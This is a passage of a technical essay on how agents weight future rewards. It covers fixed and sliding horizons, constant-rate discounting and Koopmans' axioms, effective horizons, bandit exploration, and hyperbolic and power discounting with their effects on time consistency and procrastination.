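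Ramsey found the same dependence for a person who has a fixed number of years to live and wants to leave his heirs more than he started with. If he has only a few years, he saves throughout. If he has many, he saves at first and later spends freely, which Ramsey calls "splashing". He also saves less than he would if he lived for ever.

The agent's plan stays the same even though the best action changes as time runs out. The agent knew at the start that it would accept a 4 with two offers left, and when that moment comes it still wants to. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a general condition for this consistency. At any later step, the weights the agent gives the remaining steps must be a constant multiple of the weights it gave them at the start. Equal weights up to a fixed m meet this condition because they never change.

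### Three versions of the waiting problem

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) works through a problem in which moving the end makes a large difference. It is the problem from the first section, where an agent that first stops waiting at step k earns a single reward of (k − 1)/k.

If the agent knows the end m, it waits until step m and then stops. It earns (m − 1)/m, the most any agent can earn in m steps.

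With a sliding two-step horizon, the agent always counts only the current step and the next one. It compares three plans.

| Current step | Stop now | Wait once, then stop | Wait twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0 |

The middle plan is always the best, so the agent waits, intending to stop at the next step. But by then the horizon has moved on, and waiting looks better again. The agent never stops and earns nothing. Its weights fail the condition that Lattimore and Hutter proved, because at step 1 it gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 1 and 0, but at step 2 it gives both a weight of 1. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions, as this agent does each time it expects to stop at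 the next step.

A longer sliding horizon doesn't help. An agent that looks a million steps ahead always plans to stop at the last of them, but that step keeps moving later, so the agent never stops. An agent that counts only the current step does better. At step 1, stopping and waiting both earn 0. If the agent waits, it stops at step 2 and earns 0.5.

Even so, sliding horizons are common in game-playing programs, which search a fixed number of moves ahead and usually add an estimated score for the position where the search stops. Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few strategic games reward endless delay. So the waiting problem proves that a sliding horizon can fail completely, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens in practice.

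In the third version, the end moves to infinity. For every finite m, the best policy is to wait until m, so the agent waits longer as m grows, and the limiting policy is to wait forever, which earns nothing. As the first section noted, no policy is best in this problem. Ramsey used bliss to compare infinite totals, so it doesn't help here, where every total is finite.

The agent can lose much more than a single reward in this way. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, in a passage titled "Immortal agents are lazy", describes an agent that can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work. Each day of holiday earns a reward of 1 and each working day earns 0. If the agent's life lasts 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would give it only about 73 days of holiday. As its life gets longer,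 the best first stretch of work gets longer too. In the limit the agent works for ever and earns nothing, although repeating two days of work and four of rest would have given it holidays on two thirds of all days.

### Unknown ends, aftermath and delay

Often nobody knows the last step in advance. Hutter points out that how long people are willing to run a system often depends on how well it performs. If the end is uncertain but doesn't depend on what the agent does, the designer can keep equal weights and take the expectation over possible ends. Each step then counts in proportion to the probability that the agent reaches it.

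For example, suppose the run is equally likely to end after any step from 1 to 10. The agent is certain to reach step 1, has a 90% chance of reaching step 2, and so on down to 10% for step 10. At the start, steps 6 to 10 have weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the agent reaches step 6, their weights become 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each weight has doubled, so their proportions are the same and the agent keeps to its plan. If the chance of surviving is instead the same at every step, the weights fall by a constant factor, exactly as in ordinary discounting. With a 90% chance of surviving each step, the agent in the waiting problem stops at step 4.

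This works well when failures come at random. But when people decide whether to continue the run, the probability of reaching a later step depends on the agent's own actions. The agent should then include that probability in its forecasts, because a fixed list of weights can't reflect how its actions change it.

Another objection is that the agent ignores everything after the end. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* comments that the agent is presumably retired by then, but its surroundings usually remain. The recycling robot from the first section waits for cans at its last step even when its battery is low, so whoever uses it next finds the battery nearly flat.

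A designer can correct this by scoring the final state. If a charged battery at the end is worth more than the half a can that waiting brings on average, the robot recharges. Ramsey did something similar when he had his mortal saver leave a set amount to heirs, and game-playing programs do it when they estimate the value of the last position they search. But the correction is only as good as the estimate, and a good estimate requires the designer to judge how much reward would follow the final state, which is most of the problem that the fixed end was supposed to remove.

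Hutter considers it a more serious problem that equal weights make the agent indifferent between early and late rewards. An agent that can earn 0.9 at step 10 will wait until step 100 for 0.99, though most people who run such a system would rather have the 0.9. A defender of equal weights can reply that the delay must then do some harm, and that the score should include a penalty for it. If the penalty is 0.01 per step, the agent will wait from step 9 to step 10, which raises the reward by 0.011, but not from step 10 to step 11, which raises it by only 0.009. It then stops at step 10 with any known end from 10 onwards, with the two-step sliding horizon, and with no end at all.

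Lattimore and Hutter discuss a general form of this reply, in which the environment's rewards reflect all preferences about timing and all the risks of delay. They find it elegant and note that it allows more complex preferences than a list of weights does. But they also see a use for explicit weights, which let the person in charge directly adjust how far ahead the agent looks. In the waiting problem, at least, the penalty for delay seems better than weights, because it makes the reason to hurry explicit and can be left out of tasks where delay does no harm.

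### The horizon of AIXI

Hutter designed AIXI as an ideal agent to handle every kind of task, so he could not take the end from a particular task. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he accepts that a fixed end is correct when the agent's lifetime is known, then looks for a choice that would work when it is unknown.

One candidate rule doesn't require choosing a horizon length. For each possible horizon, some action is the best one now. Since the agent has only finitely many actions, at least one must be best for arbitrarily long horizons, and the agent takes such an action. The rule always gives an answer, and it is harmless when the work divides into independent episodes. But in the waiting problem, waiting is best for every horizon that extends past the present step, so the agent waits forever. The rule also fails on the holiday problem. Hutter suspected that it works in environments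 where early actions and very late rewards are less closely linked, but he had no proof.

Another candidate is a fixed horizon so long that its exact length might not matter, such as Hutter's example of 2^65536 steps. The agent he had in mind would live for about 2^32 steps, or roughly four billion. In the holiday problem, an agent that planned for 2^65536 days would start with about 2^32768 days of work, so its life would end before its first holiday. A horizon that is far too long can be as bad as no horizon, though the same horizon would do no harm in a series of independent chess games.

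Hutter also considered letting the horizon grow with the agent's age, which avoids choosing one length for its whole life. He noted that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived.

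## Discounting at a constant rate

The standard rule in both economics and reinforcement learning has no fixed end. It multiplies a score by the discount factor γ once for each step of delay:

return at step t = u(t) + γ × u(t+1) + γ² × u(t+2) + …

The weight w(t, k) is therefore γ^(k−t). With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step from now, 0.81 if two steps and 0.35 if ten. Economists usually use a discount rate ρ instead, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 5% per step corresponds to a γ of about 0.952.

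### Samuelson's by-product

The modern form of the rule comes from an article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson was mainly trying to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from different levels of income. Ordinary market choices reveal which of two baskets of goods a person prefers, but not by how much. Samuelson therefore imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over a period, with interest on whatever was left. If the person discounts later satisfaction at a constant rate, the pattern of spending reveals how quickly extra income loses its value. The experiment can also reveal the discount rate, which equals the interest rate at which the person spends evenly over time.

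Samuelson assumed a constant rate "for simplicity". He called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum, and he disavowed any connection between his measure and welfare. So he did not claim that people follow the rule or that they should.

Economists adopted the formula almost at once despite Samuelson's doubts. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the formula for compound interest. Earlier writers had explained saving by several motives, such as self-restraint, concern for heirs and the uncertainty of life, and the new formula combined them into one number. Later experiments confirmed Samuelson's doubts. Frederick and colleagues report that virtually every assumption of the model fails in at least some situations, and that estimates of people's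 discount rates show "spectacular variation" across studies, so a designer has no single human value of γ to copy. People who depart from the model also don't regard their choices as mistakes, which counts against it as an ideal as well as a description.

### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave the rule a firmer foundation by asking which conditions would force a ranking of endless consumption streams to favour earlier satisfaction. He used five conditions. Continuity means that a slight change to a stream changes its value only slightly. Sensitivity means that changing the first step can change a stream's value. Independence means that if two streams share their first step, or share everything after it, the shared part has no effect on which stream ranks higher. Stationarity means that if two streams share their first step, removing it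 and moving everything else one step earlier leaves their order unchanged. The fifth condition is that a best stream and a worst stream exist.

Once the other conditions have led to a weighted sum, with weights w0, w1, w2 and so on, stationarity makes the discount rate constant. Adding the same score to the front of two streams contributes equally to both and moves all their other scores one step later, so their ranking now depends on the weights w1, w2, w3 and so on. Stationarity requires this ranking to be the same as before. Two lists of weights rank all streams alike only if one list is a constant multiple of the other, so w1 = γ × w0, w2 = γ × w1, and in general the weight k steps ahead is γ^k × w0.

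*The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a page on the HET (History of Economic Thought) Website, gives an example. Under stationarity, someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Many people would make the first choice but not the second. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call stationarity the most critical of the conditions empirically, and note that violations of it led economists to develop other rules.

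An agent with a fixed end violates stationarity too. If step 3 is the last step that counts, the agent prefers a score of 8 at step 3 to a score of 5 at step 2. If both scores come one step later, the 8 falls past the end, so the agent prefers the 5. Yet this agent keeps to its plans, as the previous section showed. An agent can be consistent without satisfying stationarity because stationarity concerns a single ranking made at one moment, while consistency concerns whether rankings made at different moments agree.

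Stationarity alone doesn't force γ below 1 either. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) lists stationarity among the conditions that undiscounted rules satisfy. One such rule is the overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream above another if the first stream's running total eventually stays ahead. According to the HET Website, sensitivity rules out equal weights, but the overtaking criterion weights all steps equally and still responds to an improvement at any single step.

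The version by Bleichrodt and colleagues shows more clearly what the overtaking criterion lacks, because it requires every stream to be exactly as good as some constant stream. Consider stream A, which scores 5 at step 0 and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, it beats a constant score of 0 but loses to any constant positive score, however small, so no constant stream matches it. With discounting, it is exactly as good as a constant score of 5 × (1 − γ). Bleichrodt and colleagues also require that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on a preference. *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) similarly needs no separate axiom of impatience, because its axiom of convergence serves the same purpose.

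A defender of equal weights who thinks that a tiny permanent gain should outweigh any single gain, however large, will reject the requirement, and with it the case for a γ below 1. HET Website says that this view could permit savagely harming one generation in exchange for minuscule gains to every later one. It also says that discounting could excuse environmental damage whose effects appear only in millions of years.

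Koopmans himself doubted the independence condition, because he saw no clear reason why goods consumed in different periods shouldn't affect one another's value. Samuelson gave the example that how much wine he drank yesterday affects how he trades wine against milk today. This problem is less serious for a designed agent, because the score of a moment can depend on the whole history. The condition then applies to the scores, not to the events behind them. It still rules out preferring a steady run of scores to an uneven one with the same discounted total.

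### Four practical reasons

Designers of agents have more practical reasons for using a constant rate. One is that it makes infinite sums finite. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a stream that scores 1 at every step is worth 100, and one that scores 1 only at every hundredth step, starting now, is worth about 1.58. Under equal weights, both totals would be infinite, so they couldn't be used to compare the streams. But any weights with a finite total would solve this problem, including equal weights up to a fixed end, so it isn't a reason to choose a constant rate in particular. A constant rate also fails to keep the sum finite if scores grow too fast. If they rise by 6% a step and γ is 0.95, each term is 1.007 times the one before, and the sum is infinite.

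Constant discounting also keeps plans consistent. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can give up 4 units of reward at step 2 to gain 5 at step 3. At step 0 the plan is worth −4 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.729 = 0.405. At step 2 it is worth −4 + 5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The second value is the first divided by 0.81, so a plan that looks worthwhile in advance still does when the time comes. Samuelson noticed that his imaginary spender would make the same decisions whether discounting from the start of the period or from any later moment. Some other weights also have this property, such as equal weights up to a fixed final step. Hutter notes that a constant rate is the only consistent option when a reward's weight depends only on its delay.

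γ can vary with the situation without making an agent's plans inconsistent. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) starts from axioms that include a form of consistency and derives a discount factor that can depend on the agent's state and action. For example, a delivery robot might apply 0.9 to a step on a busy road and 0.99 to a step inside the warehouse, and weight each later score by the product of the factors for the steps leading to it. Its plans stay consistent because every future still open to it shares the factors for the steps it has already taken. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) summarises Pitis's case for a variable discount, which is that a fixed one can't capture every preference we might consider rational.

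The third attraction of a constant rate is that it simplifies the Bellman equation, which links a state's value to the next state's value. If there is also no last step, a state has the same value whenever the agent reaches it, because the future looks the same from there.

The agent with one item to sell shows the difference. It receives a random offer from 1 to 6 at each step, and with a fixed end its threshold fell as time ran out. Now remove the end and let γ be 0.9. Write V for the agent's expected return before it sees an offer, so that refusing an offer is worth 0.9 × V. If it accepts only a 5 or a 6, then

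V = 1/3 × 5.5 + 2/3 × 0.9 × V

which gives a V of about 4.58 and makes refusing worth about 4.13. The agent is therefore right to refuse a 4 and accept a 5, and it can use this one rule at every step.

The agent can also find V by guessing and applying the equation repeatedly. Starting from 0, its estimates are 3.50, 4.08, 4.33 and 4.45, approaching 4.58. Each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size (a contraction), so any starting guess leads to the same answer. The guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1. Reducing an error to a hundredth of its size takes at most 44 passes at a γ of 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that guaranteed convergence is slower for an agent that learns from sampled experience without a model of its environment. Easier computation is a good reason to use the rule, but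 it doesn't show that the designer cares less about later success.

The last reason is that γ can stand for the chance of surviving each step, as in the earlier case of a run with an uncertain end. If a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down for good after every step, its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum with γ = 0.99. Discounting then accounts for the risk of breakdown and needs no preference for the present. The idea dates back to at least 1834, when the economist John Rae, quoted by Frederick and colleagues, wrote that "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals" in observing that people in dangerous occupations save less.

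Treating γ as the probability of surviving each step is correct only if the risk is constant, the agent can't influence it, and the agent's forecasts leave it out. If the forecasts already include a 1% chance of breakdown per step, setting γ to 0.99 would count that risk twice, and the effective weights would fall by about 2% a step.

### How far ahead a given γ reaches

The weights never reach zero, but most of the total lies within a limited number of steps. The steps from h onwards have a combined weight of γ^h/(1 − γ), which is a share γ^h of the whole. Setting that share to one half gives the effective horizon:

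effective horizon = ln(1/2) / ln(γ)

The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is another common measure of how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is the agent's chance of surviving each step, this sum is also the average number of steps it will last, counting the present one.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Total weight | Effective horizon at 15 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 0.4 seconds |
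| 0.95 | 14 | 20 | 0.9 seconds |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 4.6 seconds |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 46 seconds |

Hutter remarks that an agent with a γ of 0.95 can't or won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is a fair guide when rewards are similar in size. But a reward 58 steps away still has about 5% of the weight of a present one, so the agent would give up a reward of 4 now for a reward of 100 then.

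The last column matters because γ applies per step, and a step can be any length of time. A γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 69 years if each step is a year, but 4.6 seconds if the agent acts 15 times a second. If an engineer speeds up a robot's controller from one step a second to 15 and leaves γ at 0.99, the robot's effective horizon shrinks from 69 seconds to 4.6, unintentionally changing its goal. To keep the original horizon, the engineer has to replace γ with its fifteenth root, about 0.99933.

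In many applications, γ is unlikely to represent a chance of survival. By the same arithmetic, a robot that takes 15 steps a second and has a 0.99 chance of surviving each one lasts less than seven seconds on average. An engineer who sets γ to 0.99 for such a robot presumably doesn't expect it to fail that soon, and must have chosen the number for another reason.

### Why stream B never wins

Under constant discounting with no last step, stream A from the first section (5 at step 0) is worth 5, stream B (8 at step 3) is worth 8γ³ and stream C (1 at every step) is worth 1/(1 − γ).

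| γ | Stream A | Stream B | Stream C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 7.8 | 100 |

A has the highest return when γ is below 0.8, and C has the highest when γ is above 0.8. B's return exceeds A's once γ passes about 0.855, but C's is already higher than both by then. B's return is always lower than C's, since the ratio of B's return to C's is 8γ³(1 − γ), which peaks at 0.84 when γ = 0.75.

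An equal sum over five steps ranks B first, with 8 against 5 for each of the others. Constant discounting with γ = 0.8 has the same total weight of 5, and also places about half of it within the first three steps, but it ranks B last. It cuts the weight of step 3 to 0.512, which helps A, and puts about a third of the total weight after step 4, where only C scores. A designer who chose γ to match the total weight of a five-step sum would therefore get an agent with a different ranking.

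B is not the best choice at any value of γ unless its reward exceeds about 9.8. With a reward of 10, it is the best choice only when γ is between about 0.794 and 0.816. A constant rate makes it hard to favour a project with a single, moderately delayed reward when the alternatives include both a quick reward and an endless stream of small ones.

### Tasks that need a longer view

Hutter objects that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. Five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. An agent may even give up endless reward for a single immediate one. If it can either take a reward of 1 now or wait d steps and then receive 1 at every step for ever, waiting is worth γ^d/(1 − γ). At a γ of 0.99, the agent takes the single reward whenever d is 459 or more, about half a minute at 15 steps a second. Raising γ to 0.999 raises this threshold to 6,905 steps, but every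 γ below 1 has one.

As γ approaches 1, the problem with weighting rewards equally over an endless future returns. In the waiting problem, where stopping at step k earns 1 − 1/k, a discounting agent stops at about step 1/√(1 − γ). It stops at about step 10 when γ is 0.99 and step 100 when γ is 0.9999, and in the limit it never stops. The designer therefore has to fix γ below 1 in advance, and Hutter asks how to choose the value.

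For a known task, the designer can often choose a reasonable γ. A chess program with a γ of 0.999 gives a win 100 moves away 90% of the weight of an immediate one, which is probably enough to make it play for the win. The objection is much stronger for a general agent like AIXI, whose designer doesn't know what delays it will face.

### Settling for the worse option

Discounting can also stop an agent from learning which option is best. In the standard example, the bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly between options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and each try both earns something and provides information. Jacko (2019) explains in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* that the discount factor implicitly sets the balance between learning and earning. Hutter cites results showing that for any γ below 1, even an agent that makes the best possible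 use of its information can get stuck with the worse option.

Suppose an old option gives a reward of 0.25 at every step. A new option is either good, in which case each try has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1, or worthless, in which case it never gives a reward. The agent initially considers these equally likely. A single success proves that the new option is good, and the agent then keeps choosing it. After one, two and three failures in a row, the probability that it is good falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9.

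Let γ be 0.9. Each time the agent tries the new option, it gives up the 0.25 it could have had from the old one. A success brings 1 immediately and an average of 0.25 more than the old option at every later step, which adds 2.25 after discounting, for a total of 3.25. After two failures, the chance of success on the next try is 1/10, so the try is worth 0.325 and the agent makes it. After three failures, the chance is 1/18 and the try is worth only 0.18, so the agent goes back to the old option. The old option provides no information about the new one, so the agent's beliefs stay the same and it never tries the new option again. A good option has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, and the agent then earns 0.25 a step forever when it could have averaged 0.5.

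| γ | Failures before the agent gives up | Chance that it abandons a good option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 9 | 0.2% |

The agent has made no mistake by its own weights, so the objection is to the weights. An extra reward of 0.25 at every step forever adds up without limit if it isn't discounted, but at a γ of 0.9 it is worth 2.25. A higher γ makes the loss less likely but never rules it out.

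An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can avoid this problem. Jacko describes a school of research, named after the statistician Herbert Robbins, that studies such averages and treats finding the better option as more important than how the agent finds it. In the example above, an agent could try the new option at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it succeeds. If the option were good, the agent would be certain to discover this eventually. If it were worthless, the tries would become so rare that the average reward lost per step would fall to zero. A discounting agent rejects this schedule because, after enough failures, it expects another try to lose more discounted reward than it gains.

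In a short run the damage is limited, and discounting isn't the only cause. An agent that weights all rewards equally and knows when the run ends would also eventually stop trying the new option, because too few steps would remain for another try to be worthwhile.

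## Discount rates that change with delay or with age

Under a constant discount rate, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People often don't discount this way. A day's wait may matter a good deal to them if it starts now but hardly at all if it starts in a year. A designer who wants an agent's discount rate to vary can make the weights depend on the delay, meaning the number of steps between the decision and the score, or on the date, meaning the number of steps since the agent started.

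Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used the example of champagne he would drink on 26 September to distinguish weights that depend on delay from weights that depend on the date. He might give that pleasure a certain weight because the day was some months away, or because it was his birthday. Only the weight based on delay changes as the day approaches.

In the notation of the general rule, a delay-based weight w(t, k) depends only on k − t, and a date-based weight depends only on k. The sliding horizon that kept an agent waiting forever is delay-based, while a fixed end date is date-based. A constant rate is both, because γ^(k−t) and γ^k differ only by a factor that is the same for every future step.

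### Hyperbolic discounting

The best-known alternative to a constant rate is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + κd). The number κ (kappa) sets how steeply the weight falls at first. With κ = 1, a reward's present value is its amount divided by one plus the delay.

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 after d steps or a reward of 10 after d + 3 steps. The first is worth 5/(1 + d) and the second is worth 10/(4 + d), so they are equal when d = 2.

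| Steps until the 5 | Value of the 5 | Value of the 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | tie |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5 |

From ten steps away, the agent plans to wait for the 10, but when the 5 is immediately available it takes the 5, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this a preference reversal. It happens because the weight falls by half over the first step of delay but by only 8% between the tenth and the eleventh, so the three extra steps matter much more when the rewards are near. Under a constant rate, the 10 is always worth 2γ³ times as much as the 5, so at every distance the agent prefers the 10 if γ is above about 0.794 and the 5 if γ is lower.

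Lattimore and Hutter note that many people do the same with money. They plan to wait an extra day to get $110 instead of $100, but change their minds once they could have the $100 immediately.

### Which weights keep an agent to its plans

Strotz asked when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will still follow it, if all the forecasts behind it prove correct. He proved that if the weight of a moment depends only on its delay, the person must discount at a constant rate to follow the plan.

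In his three-year illustration, a person deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 compares the weights for delays of one and two years. In 1957, the same decision depends on the weights for delays of zero and one year. The person is sure to confirm the earlier plan only if the ratio of the two weights is the same both times, so the weight has to fall by the same factor in the second year of delay as in the first. The same argument applies to every later pair of years. The pleasure itself can still depend on the date, so a person who especially enjoys champagne on birthdays can still plan consistently.

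Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which an earlier section applied to fixed ends, covers weights that can change with the agent's age in any way at all. An agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each step t, there is a positive number α(t) such that

w(t, k) = α(t) × w(1, k) for every k from t onwards

If all the remaining weights are α(t) times what they were, so is the value of every remaining plan, and the best plan is still the best. Conversely, if the ratio of the weights on two future steps changes before the agent must choose between a reward at one and a reward at the other, then for some reward amounts the agent will plan to take one and later take the other. If the amounts make the two rewards equally good under the original weights, the agent will prefer one of them under the new weights. Had the other reward been slightly larger from the start, the agent would have planned to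 take it but still switched when the time came to choose.

The theorem gives a way to construct consistent weights. The designer chooses any list of weights for step 1, step 2 and so on, and the agent uses that list for its whole life. Apart from rescaling, there are no other consistent weights.

Letting the discount factor γ rise with age can make an agent's plans inconsistent. Suppose an agent uses a γ of 0.7 when young and 0.9 when older, and will later choose between a reward of 5 immediately and a reward of 10 after three more steps. The young agent plans to take the 5, because it values the 10 at only 10 × 0.7³ = 3.43. But if γ has risen to 0.9 by the time it chooses, it values the 10 at 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and waits. Hutter notes that an agent can't consistently adapt γ over time.

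Small inconsistencies in how an agent weights later rewards do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on how much the agent loses, judged by its original weights, and the limit is lower when the weights shift less in total from step to step. Rounding errors in γ therefore can't ruin a plan. Planning programs have to stop searching somewhere, and cutting off a discounted sum at a fixed number of steps ahead can't ruin a plan either, if that number is large enough.

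### An agent that expects to change its mind

An agent with hyperbolic weights may be able to predict its own reversals. Strotz described two strategies for such an agent. The first is precommitment, which means removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. He gave the example of Christmas savings clubs, which people join despite low returns. He also chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) reports that pigeons also learn to precommit in experiments. Strotz thought people would precommit more often if uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities didn't make it valuable to keep options open.

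The second strategy, consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those the person will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter formalize this by treating the agent as a series of players in a game, one for each step, with their own weights.

In their example, the agent at step 1 gives the first three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it will give the second and third steps weights of 3 and 1. At step 1, it can take a reward of 4 and nothing afterwards, which is worth 8. Or it can take a reward of 1 and go on to step 2, where it must choose between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. Under the step 1 weights, going on is worth 2 + 3 = 5 if it later takes the immediate 3, and 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 if it takes 1 followed by 3.

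An agent that assumes its weights will stay the same goes on, expecting 9. But at step 2 the immediate 3 is worth 9 and the alternative is worth 3 + 3 = 6, so it takes the 3 and ends up with 5. An agent that first works out what it will choose later takes the 8. If that agent could bind itself at step 1 to the patient choice, it would gain as long as binding itself reduced the value it receives by less than 1.

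Lattimore and Hutter prove that when the weights have a finite total, there is at least one policy that no single player can improve on by changing its own action. There may be several such solutions. In their version of the waiting problem, stopping earns 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and so on. With a two-step sliding horizon, one solution is to stop at any odd step and the other is to stop at any even step. The first earns 1/2 and the second earns 2/3, both far better than waiting forever. The player at step 1 could choose the better solution because it moves first, but the choice isn't guaranteed to be this easy in general. The agent must also know exactly how its weights will change. Lattimore and Hutter see the possibility of several solutions as another reason to use consistent weights from the start, which seems right for a designer who is free to choose.

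An inconsistent agent's performance is also hard to judge, because its evaluations at different steps disagree. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls an estate and dies within the year, leaving control to the next. No single brother's preferences determine what is best for the family. In practice, Strotz would have trusted people to divide their resources between dates that were all at least a couple of years away. A designer could similarly have the agent commit to the choices it favours while the rewards are still distant, but the agent would then no longer use delay-based weights when it acted.

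### Farsightedness that grows with age

Power discounting uses a list of date-based weights that fall as a power of the date, such as 1/k². A closely related list that Hutter uses is

w(t, k) = 1/(k(k + 1))

Each of these weights equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). When we add up the weights from step k onwards, the second part of each one cancels the first part of the next, which leaves 1/k. The steps from k + h onwards have a total weight of 1/(k + h), which is half of 1/k when h = k. The effective horizon therefore equals the agent's age. At step 1,000, for example, half of the remaining weight lies within the next 1,000 steps.

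The agent becomes more patient at later steps. Suppose it can have a reward of 5 at step k or 10 at step k + 3. It takes the 5 if k is 6 or less and waits for the 10 if k is 7 or more. For any given k, it makes the same choice no matter when it considers the offer, because the weights of the two steps never change.

This growing patience solves a problem with constant rates. In the earlier bandit example, an agent with any constant γ below 1 abandons the new option after enough failures, even if it is better than the old one, which gives 0.25 at every step. Under the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), the steps after k together weigh k times as much as step k, so discovering at step k that the new option is good is worth 1 + 0.25k. After three failures, the chance of success on the next try is 1/18, so one more try is better than giving up for good if (1 + 0.25k)/18 is more than 0.25, which is true from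 step 15 onwards. After four failures it is true from step 31, and after five from step 63. The agent therefore never gives up for good, and if the new option is good, it eventually finds this out. Hutter reports that these weights have this advantage in bandit problems generally and in some wider classes of environment.

The designer no longer has to fix one horizon for the agent's whole life, but must still choose how fast the horizon grows with age. With weights of k^(−1−ε), the horizon is about (2^(1/ε) − 1) times the agent's age. This multiple is 3 when ε is 0.5 and about 0.41 when ε is 2.

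Another difficulty is that choices depend on when the agent's step count began. An agent at step 1,000 will pass up a reward of 5 now for 10 in three steps. If an engineer restarts it and the count goes back to 1, the 5 is weighted by 1/2 and the 10 by 1/20, so the agent takes the 5. If the count went back to 1 at every step, the weights would depend on delay alone, and the reversals would return. The designer therefore needs to preserve the step count through restarts and decide what count a copy of an old agent should start with.

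Constant rates are still the usual assumption in the theory of general agents. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines its agent with a constant γ and discusses other weights in an appendix.

### Procrastination in a simulation

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) compared these rules in an agent that already knew how its environment worked. At each of 200 steps, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move along a path that gave nothing for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the 4 returned it to the start of the path. The agent planned by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead, or seven in the power-discounting run. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

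| Weights | What the agent did | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, γ of 0.4 or less | always took the 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Constant rate, γ of 0.6 or more | always followed the path | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | always took the 4, planning to start on the path next | 792 | 200 |
| Power, k^(−1.01) | took the 4 for about 100 steps, then increasingly followed the path | 15,412 | 0 |

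The hyperbolic agent procrastinated for the whole run. At every step it planned to take one more reward of 4 and then go for the 1,000. Lamont and colleagues tried values of κ from 1 to 3, and the agent procrastinated this way only at 1.8. At lower values it always planned to take the 4, and at higher values it always followed the path. The power-discounting agent kept to its plans and became more farsighted, but because it was impatient early on, it earned less than half of the reward it could have.

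These results are more useful as illustrations of the two patterns than as evidence of when to expect them. In Lamont and colleagues' printed hyperbolic formula, a higher κ reduces the weight of distant rewards, yet their agent became more farsighted as κ rose. At κ = 1.8, a reward of 1,000 five steps away is worth 100, so an agent that planned exactly would have started on the path immediately.

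The formula does lead to procrastination at higher values of κ. At κ = 10, starting now is worth 1,000/51, or 19.6, while taking the 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/61, or 20.4. The agent takes the 4, then faces the same comparison at the next step. The power-discounting result has a similar problem, because the printed weights already make the 1,000 worth about 164 at step 1, far more than a few rewards of 4. So the hundred impatient steps probably come from the approximate planning method, or from a difference between the program and the printed formula.

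### Uncertainty about the risk of waiting

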